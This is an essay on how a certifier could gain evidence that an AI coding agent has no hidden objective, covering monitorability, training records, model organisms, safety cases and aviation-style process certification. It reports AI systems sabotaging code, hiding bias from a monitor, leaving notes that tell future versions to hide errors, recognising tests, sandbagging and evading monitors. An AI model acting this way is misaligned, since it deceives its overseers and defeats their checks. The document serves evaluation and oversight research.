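Researchers test this kind of evidence by putting a model in scenarios where they can establish whether it misbehaved, then seeing how much its reasoning would help a monitor catch it. OpenAI calls this monitorability and defines it, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, as the extent to which the chain of thought "contains incriminating information about the model's misbehavior". OpenAI measures it both when the model has no special reason to hide anything and when testers give it an incentive to evade the monitor.

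When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra was significantly less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most output lengths when the monitor had the full context. Forkast reports that measured control over written reasoning rose from 16.1% in Sol to 60.9% in Astra. A model that can choose what appears in its reasoning can also leave things out, though Forkast presents the increase as an improvement.

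Part of the explanation may be Astra's architecture, which passes information through some of the same layers repeatedly so that the model can do more computation before it writes anything. The experts Fortune (2026) interviewed worried less about Astra itself than that other companies would take the technique further, until people could not follow a model's reasoning at all. Several OpenAI researchers had given some warning of this when they co-wrote a 2025 paper that called the monitoring of reasoning valuable but "fragile", as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* recalls.

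OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says that Astra-class models could evade OpenAI's monitors under adversarial conditions, but that the evidence comes largely from tests in which researchers instructed the model to do so. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and believes that the risk may largely be confined to tasks needing little reasoning. It also found Astra less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. This comparison is reassuring if it is based on what Astra did, but to the extent that it is based on reading Astra's reasoning, a less monitorable model would score better without behaving better.

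An incriminating passage in the coding agent's reasoning is strong evidence against it, but clean reasoning is evidence in its favour only to the extent that a misaligned agent would have written its plans down. The models Heidari and colleagues studied usually recognised tests without mentioning it, so the absence of a stated plan may also be weak evidence. A developer can make the problem worse by penalising bad reasoning during training. Großmann cites evidence that this can encourage concealment, and that monitoring becomes less reliable when agents know they are being monitored. The certifier therefore needs to know whether the developer ever used a reasoning monitor's output to train the agent.

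### The training record

Developers keep records of the examples a model learned from, the behaviour they rewarded, and the changes between checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). If the coding agent earned thousands of rewards by tampering with the tests it was supposed to pass, the certifier should expect it to do the same once deployed. If a thorough search finds no such rewards, one plausible source of a hidden objective becomes less likely.

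Smith and colleagues describe a case in which the training record would have been more informative than the model's outputs. Farquhar and colleagues trained a model to summarise and judge loan applications, using data that rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities. A monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality in the summaries, and the model learned to favour those nationalities without explicitly mentioning them. A person reading the summaries could easily miss the bias, but it was plain in the rewards.

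Comparing checkpoints can show when a habit appeared. For example, Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that OpenAI's models reasoned more about the test situation as capability training went on. Researchers can also compare activations. Minder and colleagues, whose work Sheshadri and colleagues summarise, had a language model examine how a model's activations changed after narrow extra training. It identified the subject of the training significantly more accurately than investigators that could only question the trained model. The same comparison would be harder for the coding agent, because a full training run changes a model in far more ways.

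A model can learn something other than what its developer rewards. For example, an agent that relied on guardrails would have looked the same in Santos-Grueiro's test layouts as one that avoided lava. Betley and colleagues found that training on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment, so a training record that contains nothing about sabotage does not rule it out.

Treutlein and colleagues generated the training examples for one of their saboteurs by instructing another model to sabotage, then deleting the instruction and the private reasoning. When asked to continue the words "The next time I'm deployed", the saboteur wrote that it planned to insert vulnerabilities and back doors. Treutlein and colleagues think it may have picked up the goal through subliminal learning, in which one model acquires another's traits from outputs that do not openly express them. However, the training examples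 did contain acts of sabotage, which a careful reader could have found.

Nobody seems to have measured how often an auditor with a complete training record would detect a flaw in a large model. Two outside assessments at OpenAI may begin to fill this gap. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo will examine whether training gave OpenAI's models an incentive to work covertly against their developers' intentions. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. METR will be able to sample checkpoints, training episodes and the records of OpenAI's own monitors. OpenAI signed the agreements on 16 November 2026, and both assessments were still plans when Mowshowitz wrote twelve days later.

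### The record in real use

A developer usually uses its own model before selling it, so the coding agent may already have been in internal use for months. Anthropic, for example, has Claude write research code, monitor other agents and help assess new models. Apollo's assessment of OpenAI will also examine whether models have attempted subversion during internal use.

Such a record is most useful when the work it covers resembles the work the certificate covers. Treutlein and colleagues' saboteur models learned to sabotage Anthropic, and they sabotaged much less elsewhere. On customers' coding tasks, the two models that had learned from examples of subtle sabotage committed clear sabotage less than 1% of the time, so customers' logs alone would have made them look nearly harmless. A clean internal record could likewise mislead a customer if the agent behaved well for its developer and badly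 for someone else.

Treutlein and colleagues partially tested the value of a use record as evidence without releasing a saboteur to real customers. They took recorded work sessions, had each model rewrite a single step, and asked another model to grade the result. When the grader looked for clear sabotage, such as destruction that could not be a mistake, it never flagged the harmless models. When it looked for subtle flaws that might be sabotage, it flagged some in every model's work, because harmless models also write bad code. A reviewer of real logs therefore has to choose between missing careful sabotage and wrongly flagging harmless agents.

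Developers would like to rely on the longer records of earlier models. But even a spotless record for GPT-5.6 Sol would be weak evidence about Astra unless OpenAI could explain why the change in architecture and the fall in monitorability don't matter. Sol's record is also less convincing than it appears if reviewers relied on its written reasoning to find misbehaviour and Astra writes down less of its reasoning.

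Usage records also help auditors build better tests. In March 2026 Anthropic described giving its automated auditor real resources from deployment and measuring how easily the auditor's test sessions could still be told apart from real coding work.

### Flaws that nobody planted

Model organisms matter when an auditor finds nothing wrong. The certifier then has to assume that the audit method would catch about the same share of accidental flaws as of planted ones. If the auditor finds the coding agent planting a back door, the certifier can interpret that result without model organisms.

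Some evidence supports this assumption. Anthropic says that methods from the game with four teams informed its later audits of production models. The agent that found 7 of 10 planted behaviours also found tendencies in Claude 4 that nobody had planted, including a "spiritual bliss" state into which some conversations drifted. But Claude 4 was not hiding that tendency, so the finding is better evidence that the agent can detect odd behaviour than that it can detect concealed objectives.

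Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested the assumption more directly. They gave small models three harmless quirks, such as false beliefs about baking cakes or a habit of mentioning submarines whenever the subject was military. They trained in each quirk with seven different methods, adjusting the training so that the models showed it about equally often. They then tried to detect the quirks with four tools for reading activations. How easily a tool revealed a quirk varied greatly with the training method, and no method consistently made the quirks easiest to detect.

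In one method, the researchers blended the quirk into a stage of the model's ordinary training instead of adding it afterwards. This is probably closer to how an accidental flaw would arise, and it often made the quirk harder to find. Quirks that models learned by imitating another model's outputs were generally much harder still to find. If the coding agent's flaws resemble these quirks, current tools would find them less often than the tools' success rates on most model organisms suggest.

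*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) shows that those rates can also be too low, because narrow training can damage a model and make it harder to investigate. One model organism had learned to answer questions about buying cars with only "yes" or "no", even when asked to explain a decision. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 models from the same collection with a gentler method, which made them write more like ordinary models. They also re-examined 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models using the logit lens, which translates activations into likely words. It revealed more about the quirk in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. An undamaged agent might therefore be easier to investigate than some model organisms. The certifier does not know which error is larger, so simply marking the rates down might not correct them.

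A method that works on one planted flaw may not even work on another. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) examined models that had become broadly misaligned after narrow training. Removing a pattern of activations associated with misalignment from a model trained on bad medical advice made that model behave better. Removing the corresponding pattern found in a model trained on insecure code made the medical-advice model behave worse. Misalignment may have no common internal signature that a probe could detect.

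Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models trained in many different ways, because nobody knows which of them best resemble future frontier models. A cautious certifier would also use the lowest success rate, which is about 22% in AuditBench, rather than 51%. Even this is not a true worst case, since accidental flaws may be harder to find than any that researchers have planted.

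Researchers could also test their detectors on failures from real use that nobody planted, such as those in the logs of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. But people collect only the failures they have noticed, so these test cases would leave out unnoticed failures, which a certifier most needs to know about.

### Which claims need internal evidence

Seth and Sankarapu divide safety claims by the evidence that can support them. They consider behavioural tests sufficient for claims about bias, robustness within stated limits, and the presence of a capability. For example, the developer can prove that the coding agent can repair a certain kind of fault by having it repair one. They think claims that a model has no hidden objective or does not deceive also need evidence from inside the model, because it could hide either during testing.

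The claim in the coding agent's certificate is about an absence, so it needs internal evidence. The developer might also claim that the agent is unable to hack a bank, which is harder to classify. Seth and Sankarapu's category covers only the presence of a capability, and a model could make a claim of absence look true by sandbagging. In Taylor and colleagues' game, probes did not help the auditors enough to solve that problem.

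AuditBench is consistent with this division, even though the best behavioural tools found more hidden behaviours than the tools that used activations. Every behaviour in AuditBench shows up in outputs when an investigator asks the right question, whereas Seth and Sankarapu are concerned with a model that would not show its objective in any test. Behavioural tools could not succeed against such a model, though AuditBench gives little reason to think that current internal tools would.

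Seth and Sankarapu concede that interpretability is "not yet mature enough to close that gap on its own". They propose a voluntary trial in which a developer supplies three kinds of internal evidence for a claim and an independent verifier tries to reproduce them. The three are a probe, activation patching, which alters parts of the model's internal computation to find which ones produce the behaviour, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training, to see whether the relevant pattern emerged then. They hope that agreement among the three would be more convincing than any one of them. However, all three would come from the same model's activations, so they could all miss the same problem.

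The probe would have to score at least 0.95 on concealment scenarios that the developer had not used. Seth and Sankarapu base this threshold on Apollo's range of 0.96 to 0.999, but Kumar's results suggest that a probe might reach it by detecting instructions to deceive. Seth and Sankarapu estimate that the simpler parts of the trial are feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that the full trial is out of reach for models above 405 billion if the weights have to stay sealed.

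The trial would also be limited to claims that a verifier can settle on a set of test cases. For example, a verifier can test the claim that a model reliably refuses to help with biological weapons by checking whether each answer is a refusal. No comparable set of cases settles whether the coding agent has a hidden objective, so the trial would have to begin with claims for which behavioural tests already provide much of the evidence. Seth and Sankarapu say that if internal evidence proves impossible to reproduce reliably, governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to support.

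## Safety cases as a substitute for proof

A certifier can learn something about the coding agent from audits, probes and training records, but none of them is enough to support the certificate. Someone has to argue from this evidence to the claim being certified, and a safety case is that argument in writing. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Unlike a proof, it can include steps that are only probable, so it needs to make clear where it could be wrong.

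### Claim, argument, evidence and defeater

The main claim in the coding agent's case is the one stated on the certificate, that Agent 3.1 will not covertly work against its operators while it runs on the company's test servers. The evidence is whatever an outsider can inspect, such as logs and test results. The argument is the reasoning from the evidence to the claim, usually through smaller claims that are easier to check.

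A small safety case might start from the premise that the agent would work against its operators only if it had a harmful goal or habit. The developer then makes three claims. The first is that the agent did no covert harm in 10,000 test tasks and 10,000 tasks inside the developer's own company, based on a reviewing model's assessment of the logs. The second is that the agent never wrote down a plan to do harm during those tasks, based on the output of a monitor that read its reasoning. The third is that a harmful goal or habit would have shown up in the agent's actions or reasoning, based on tests of model organisms (models deliberately given flaws), whose flaws nearly always showed up.

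If the three claims are true, the agent has no harmful goal or habit. The probability that this conclusion is false is therefore at most the sum of the doubts about the three claims. With 1% doubt about actions, 1% about reasoning and 3% about detection, the certifier could have up to 5% doubt about the conclusion. In the earlier example where a wrongful pass was 1,000 times as harmful as a wrongful refusal, the certifier could accept only about 0.1% doubt. Each extra step an argument depends on adds doubt, so a longer argument isn't necessarily stronger.

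A defeater is a reason that, if true, would undermine a step in the case. Some are reasons to think a claim is false, such as a customer's discovery of a back door that the agent planted. Others remove the support for a claim without suggesting that it is false. These are easier to overlook because nothing has visibly gone wrong.

Suppose a critic points out that nobody has tested the reviewing model on back doors in build scripts, the files that turn source code into a finished program. If the model can't recognise such back doors, its 20,000 clean verdicts are no evidence that the build scripts are free of them. The developer then has engineers hide 300 back doors in build scripts, and the reviewing model finds them all. By the 3/n rule, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate for back doors like these is 1%. The agent might still hide a back door more cleverly than the engineers did, but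 the developer has answered the critic's objection.

A second critic reads the training records and discovers that, for two weeks, the developer penalised the agent whenever the monitor flagged its reasoning. This may have taught the agent not to make harmful plans, or only not to write them down. Seeing more clean reasoning would not show which it learned, so the claim about reasoning may be true but now gives very little support for alignment. The claim about detection also loses its support, because the model organisms had no such training. This defeater therefore succeeds, and the developer can either retrain the agent from a checkpoint saved before those two weeks or drop the claim of alignment and argue for control instead.

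### From reactors and oil platforms to AI

Nearly 4,000 years ago, the Code of Hammurabi, which Bloomfield and Rushby quote, prescribed death for a builder whose badly built house collapsed and killed its owner. A safety case, by contrast, has to persuade someone that a system is safe before it is used. British nuclear operators began to write such justifications after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. In 1988, explosions and fire on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended requiring every platform's operator to show that it had identified and controlled the major hazards, and regulations made in 1992 required this. Air traffic services and the British armed forces also adopted safety cases.

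Regulators liked the method partly because platforms differ, and an operator knows its own platform better than a regulator writing general rules does. AI developers likewise know their own systems better than regulators do. In March 2024 Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and Larsen proposed safety cases for advanced AI and sorted the possible arguments into four kinds. Three correspond to the claims of inability, control and alignment. In the fourth, the developer defers to AI advisers that have already earned trust.

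Later that year, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. It left out companies that build products on other firms' models, although such a company may know more than the model's developer about the servers its coding agent will work on.

Balesni and colleagues applied the method to scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Their three main arguments were that the model cannot scheme, that it cannot do serious harm by scheming, and that safeguards would stop it. They used evidence of alignment only as support, and acknowledged that nobody had yet confidently satisfied many of the assumptions behind the arguments.

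### Apollo's four claims

Apollo's pilot assessment of OpenAI is the fullest current example of testing such an argument on real models. According to Mowshowitz, a team of six from Apollo will work inside the company for four months to assess four claims about subversion, meaning covert work against the developer's intentions. The claims are that training did not incentivise subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

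To support the claim about training, Apollo would have to search the training episodes and find none in which a model earned a higher reward by deceiving people or disabling a check. Taken literally, the claim would be false if even one deception was rewarded this way, though a handful among millions may have taught the model nothing. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that while OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol, the model began leaving instructions that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user. Apollo could check whether training encouraged this by comparing the rewards for episodes with such instructions to the rewards for similar episodes without them.

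Evidence from training may also reveal scheming that tests of the finished model miss. Apollo Research thinks scheming is probably substantially easier to detect during training than in the final checkpoint, but says it is very uncertain about this.

Clean results support the claim about tests only if the tests would have caught a subversive model, which is doubtful when models recognise so many tests as tests. One well-documented act of subversion in a test would refute the claim. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that OpenAI and Apollo found behaviour consistent with scheming in several models in controlled tests, so the claim would have been hard to defend for those models. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports that in July 2026 it found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it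 was compared with. This is a more modest finding, because a model can meet that standard and still scheme as much as its predecessors did.

The claim about internal use concerns the past, so complete logs could in principle settle it. But the answer depends on what counts as subversion and as internal use. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. If a model covertly evaded OpenAI's controls during internal use in any of these incidents, the claim is false. The Hugging Face attack happened during a test of hacking ability, so OpenAI could argue that it doesn't count. Apollo therefore needs to define both terms before it reads the logs.

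The claim about reasoning concerns what a monitor would notice if a model planned subversion, so testers can provoke subversion and count how often a monitor that reads the reasoning catches it. They also need to set a minimum detection rate in advance, or nobody will know how many misses refute the claim. The drop in monitorability that OpenAI reported for Astra is evidence against the claim.

If this last claim fails, the claims about tests and internal use also become weaker, because reviewers discover some subversion only by reading a model's reasoning. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model attempted subversion during internal use. A clean record reduces that chance to 1.1% if reviewers would have noticed an attempt 90% of the time, but only to 7.2% if they would have noticed 30% of the time.

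All four claims could be true of a misaligned model. A coding agent could have picked up a hidden objective from its pretraining text without ever being rewarded for subversion. It could recognise every strong test and behave well in it, and find no opportunity worth taking during internal use. Even a monitor that could detect any plan by the agent to betray its operators would find nothing if the agent had not yet had a reason to make one.

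An aligned agent could also fail to satisfy the four claims, for instance because it reasons in a form that nobody can read. The claims provide better support for control than for alignment. If a monitor can reliably detect plans for subversion and stop the agent before it acts, the agent may be safe to use wherever the monitor is running. The certificate would then have to make the monitor a condition of use.

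### OpenAI's safety cases and Anthropic's Risk Reports

OpenAI describes Apollo's work as complementary to its own safety cases. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI called these cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI attributed this difficulty to the complexity that emerges at each new level of AI capability. Its guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not the later use of models inside or outside the company. One guideline was that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, a rule that would have prevented the successful defeater in the coding agent's case.

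OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company relies heavily on security and sandboxing during training because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". Alignment and system-level controls become more important as a model gains wider access. The argument for a training run is therefore mostly about control, while the argument for release depends more on alignment. OpenAI says it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, but that evidence has the same weaknesses as any other evidence of alignment.

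According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI's leaders proposed on 30 November that developers should make their safety argument earlier, by showing that their safeguards are sufficient before they build more powerful systems. The first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI's leaders also warned that even a system designed to follow human intentions could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding.

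Anthropic instead publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, which are supposed to give an overall picture of the risk from its models. They include threat models, evidence, safeguards and reviews of past decisions, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. A safety case for a training run has to justify a particular decision, so critics can ask which failed claim should stop the run. That question can be harder to ask about a Risk Report because it gives an overall picture. But a Risk Report can cover dangers that no single decision creates. Anthropic has said that it will work towards seeking comprehensive, public outside reviews of these reports.

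METR compared the August 2026 Risk Report with Anthropic's internal data as part of a larger investigation into how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Faster progress matters to a certifier because each new model needs new evidence. Four researchers spent 11 weeks on the investigation, and METR published its findings on 5 November. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR read public and private versions of the Risk Report and interviewed employees.

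METR agreed with Anthropic that AI was speeding up the company's work. It estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

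But METR said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who had read her colleagues' findings, thought Anthropic had already crossed its own policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Her comment appears in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Some of the evidence was hard even for METR to check. In informal polls and interviews, employees using Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Readers could check much less, because Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. For example, METR said it saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks to further progress, but the analysis behind this was redacted. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked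 out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who complained that the report "is missing too much".

METR investigated the speed of research and did not settle whether Anthropic's models have hidden objectives. A critique from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined Anthropic's alignment assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview. The critic agreed with Anthropic's main conclusions, but substantially because of prior beliefs. The weak step was the claim that the assessment would probably have caught a coherently misaligned model, which corresponds to the claim about detection in the coding agent's case.

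Anthropic had argued partly that Mythos Preview was not capable enough to evade monitoring. The critic considered the experiments supporting this claim fairly weak, because the model may often have recognised the tests and the testers may not have drawn out its full ability. A misaligned model could have failed them on purpose. METR similarly questioned the methodology of a Risk Report but affirmed that the risk was low, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Such agreement is not much use to a certifier who starts with different beliefs, since the safety case itself was supposed to supply the reasons to agree.

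### A plausible mechanism

In July 2026, *Alignment Plausibility* (Williams, Zannone and Mateen, 2026) proposed giving the developer's methods a larger role in the safety argument for AI in healthcare. A company seeking approval for a new health product usually has to show biological plausibility, which means a well-evidenced causal path from the way the product works to its intended result. For example, the maker of a cuffless blood-pressure monitor explains how its light signal tracks blood flow. The paper proposes a similar requirement for the behaviour of AI systems.

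A developer would establish alignment plausibility by showing that its choice of values for the system, its training of the system towards them and its oversight of the system in use are consistent with safe and beneficial outcomes. It would also provide evidence from before and after release that the system conforms to those values. If oversight detects a problem, the developer would have to revise the values or the training. Williams and colleagues compare this to how society comes to trust human therapists, who follow an ethical code, train for years and discuss their work with a supervisor. Their example is a safety case for TheraGPT, a fictional therapy product.

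The safety case for a therapy chatbot relies on trust in the system itself because the other kinds of safety case do not suit therapy. A chatbot that discusses suicide can obviously cause harm, so developers cannot claim that it is unable to. Filters that check one message at a time can miss harms that build up over months, such as a user's growing dependence on the chatbot.

Williams and colleagues consider their claims about values, training and oversight together sufficient for trust, which seems too strong. In one training method they discuss, a language model judges another model's answers against a written list of values. They warn that the same commercial incentives may have shaped both models, so the judge could approve the faults it is supposed to correct. Oversight might reveal such faults in a therapy product with thousands of regular users, but it is less likely to reveal a coding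 agent that is waiting to misbehave until it runs on a machine without logs.

Relying on a plausible mechanism without outcome data has proved dangerous in medicine. People who have irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. The drugs did suppress them, but in 1989 the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that patients on two of these drugs were dying at more than twice the rate of patients on a placebo.

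A mechanism can still deserve some weight before outcome data arrive. If a well-understood mechanism gives a certifier good reason to be confident in an agent from the start, the certifier needs far fewer clean test runs. How much weight the mechanism deserves depends on how often the developer of a misaligned agent could make an equally convincing case. Biologists know enough to reject many proposed mechanisms, but almost any AI developer can describe good values, careful training and regular oversight.

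Suppose that 10% of agents are misaligned, and that developers can make a convincing case for alignment plausibility for 95% of aligned agents and 90% of misaligned ones. A convincing case then lowers the probability of misalignment only from 10% to 9.5%, while failure to make one raises it to 18%. For now, alignment plausibility may therefore be more useful for refusing certificates than for granting them. Williams and colleagues themselves use it to rule products out, arguing that no product aligned mainly to keep users engaged will ever be truly psychologically safe.

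They accept that the science of alignment is much less mature than physiology and pharmacology, but see this as a reason to adopt the standard now, to press developers to create the missing methods. That may be good research policy, but a certifier who has to decide about an agent this year can't rely on methods that don't exist yet.

### The Nimrod and the conclusion chosen in advance

The main objection to safety cases is that the people who write them usually want approval, and look for evidence to support a conclusion they have already chosen. The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped and reached a very hot duct.

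The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before the accident. In his 2009 report on the accident, the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". Many of those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had been flying for more than thirty years, and they treated the case as paperwork. BAE left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the work without reading BAE's reports.

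An AI developer could easily make the same mistake. After months of using the coding agent without trouble, its employees may see the safety case as a formality to complete before the sale. They could also keep adding evidence that is easy to collect, such as more test runs without failures, while nobody investigates whether the agent can tell when it is being tested.

Haddon-Cave thought that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss of Nimrod XV230. He proposed calling safety cases "risk cases" so that the people writing them would concentrate on finding risks. The Nimrod loss is therefore evidence against careless safety cases more than against the method itself. But the method depends on people being careful even when they expect to find that a system is safe, so it needs some safeguard against carelessness.

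One protection is adversarial review, in which a separate group tries to make the case fail. Reviewers have to read the evidence and have a reason to look for faults, and QinetiQ's role shows that hiring an independent adviser does not guarantee this. They also need to hear about problems that nobody wrote down. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx says that a company's employees help outside assessors find their blind spots. METR's work at Anthropic is a more encouraging example. Its researchers compared the public Risk Report with private evidence and said openly that the report understated the acceleration.

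A certifier could also test the reviewers by inserting ten serious errors into a copy of the safety case and counting how many they find. Even if they found all ten, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of such errors they miss would be 26%, so the certifier would need to insert many more errors to get a precise estimate.

The other protection is to make claims that evidence can refute. An engineer can check the claim "Leaking fuel cannot reach the hot duct" by inspecting the aircraft, whereas "The aircraft is acceptably safe" is so broad that the people making it can explain away most bad news. Apollo's four claims are closer to the one about fuel, provided that Apollo and OpenAI agree beforehand on what would count against each of them. Apollo also plans to list the questions it could not assess, which would make it harder to present a gap in the evidence as a clean result.

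In the coding agent's safety case, the hardest claim to refute is that the checks would have revealed a harmful goal or habit. Reviewers can test this claim by training a version of the agent with a hidden objective and putting it through the same checks. If that version passes them all, the claim fails, even if the real agent is aligned. If the checks catch it, reviewers still can't be sure they would catch flaws that arose by accident.

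## Certifying the process instead of the system

A certifier who cannot tell whether the finished coding agent has a hidden objective can look at how the developer built it. Under a process-based standard, a product passes if people made and checked it in an approved way.

Canned food is a simple example. An inspector cannot find out whether a sealed tin of beans contains live botulism spores without opening it, and then nobody can sell it. So the canner heats the beans to about 121°C for at least three minutes, and the inspector checks the temperature records. The argument for trusting the tins has three premises and a conclusion:

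1. Nobody can measure the property well enough in the finished product.
2. Some ways of making the product reliably give it the property.
3. An inspector can check whether the maker used one of those ways.
4. Compliance is therefore evidence that the product has the property.

All three premises are true of tinned food. Food scientists could open their test tins because they didn't have to sell them, so they showed that the heating works by putting known numbers of spores into food, heating it, and counting the survivors.

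It is hard to establish that a training method reliably produces aligned agents if nobody can measure whether an agent is aligned. Researchers could get partial evidence by planting a back door with a known trigger in a model, putting the model through the developer's usual training, and then trying the trigger. This would show whether the training removes planted back doors, but perhaps not whether it prevents a hidden objective from forming by accident.

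Compliance is also harder to check than a temperature. An inspector can confirm that the developer held a review of the training data and see who signed the minutes, but cannot tell whether anyone thought hard about what they read. The Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser, as a good process requires, but the adviser supported it without reading the manufacturer's reports.

### How airborne software wins approval

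The strongest case for certifying a process is DO-178C, the guidance that most makers of software for commercial aircraft follow. RTCA, an American non-profit, published it in December 2011 as an update of DO-178B, from 1992. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, accepts DO-178C as one way to show that software meets the rules. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) lets a company choose another way, but a company that chooses DO-178C must follow it in all applicable respects.

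Engineers first work out what would happen to the aircraft if a piece of software failed, and the answer determines the software's level. The DO-178B figures below come from Rushby (2011), *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Tolerable rate per flight hour | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The aircraft cannot continue to fly and land safely | 1 in a billion | 66 |
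| B | A large loss of safety margin, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 1 in 10 million | 65 |
| C | A smaller but significant loss of safety margin | 1 in 100,000 | 57 |
| D | Minor | No figure | 28 |
| E | None | No figure | 0 |

An objective specifies what the developer must achieve, but not how. One objective is that the finished program complies with its requirements. Developers must also be able to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that exercise it. For example, if reverse thrust must not engage in the air, an engineer has to be able to point to the lines of code that prevent it. For some objectives, people outside the development team must check that the developer has met them.

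The one-in-a-billion figure comes from a rough calculation. A hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years fly about ten million hours in total. If each aircraft has ten systems, and each system can fail catastrophically in ten ways, each of those hundred failures must happen less than about once in a billion hours for the fleet to have a good chance of avoiding them all.

Nobody measures whether the software achieves that rate. Engineers can calculate how often a mechanical system will fail from the failure rates of its parts, but Rapita Systems' *Introduction to DO-178C* explains that they have no agreed way to do this for design errors. A programming mistake is present from the day somebody makes it, rather than developing through wear like a fault in a bolt. The industry therefore asks developers to look for design errors in prescribed ways, and to look harder at the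 higher levels.

The tolerable failure rate drops a hundredfold between level B and level A, yet DO-178B adds only one objective, along with more independent checking. Rushby calls this a conundrum, because all the objectives concern correctness and it is not obvious why more evidence of correctness should mean fewer failures per hour.

Rushby argues that the process makes the software more likely to be perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure however long people use it. The probability of failure is at most the probability that the program is imperfect multiplied by the probability that an imperfect program fails. Aircraft certification in effect treats the second probability as 1, so the process has to make imperfection very unlikely. If level A software fails less than once in a billion hours, the process would have to leave fewer than one program in a billion imperfect.

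Rushby doubts that it does. Known incidents suggest that recent software fails about once in ten million hours, or more often. Aircraft makers test their systems so heavily that even an imperfect program may fail less than once in 1,000 hours. In that case, the process could leave as many as one program in 10,000 imperfect and the record would look the same.

Even that would be very useful to a certifier. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, someone who is already 95% confident that a system has no faults can expect n hours of failure-free testing to be followed by about 10n more. Without that prior confidence, the same tests would give only an even chance of n more. So if a new type of aircraft will fly 100,000 hours in its first year, 10,000 hours of failure-free testing are enough to start, and the first year's flights then support confidence in the second. A good process thus gives the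 coding agent's certifier the prior confidence that clean test runs could not justify.

### What the accident record suggests

Rushby wrote in 2011 that no crash in passenger service had been attributed to a software error. Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, reports the same for aircraft losses, when more than 22,000 certified jets were in service. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, still make the claim for software certified under the standard. Software has also prevented crashes. Ground-proximity warning systems have largely ended accidents in which disoriented pilots flew sound aircraft into the ground, which used to account for half of all aviation deaths.

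This record depends on what counts as a software error. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after software repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to false readings from a sensor. The software did what its designers had specified. Bloomfield and Rushby classify the crashes as system failures, in which components can meet their requirements and still combine to cause a disaster.

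Daniels describes an earlier accident in which an Airbus A320 ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw. Its software blocked reverse thrust and other braking until it detected that the aircraft was on the ground, which is a sensible precaution in the air. But the aircraft touched down on one side first, on a wet runway, and the software took several seconds to detect the landing. Two people died, although the software had again implemented its requirements correctly.

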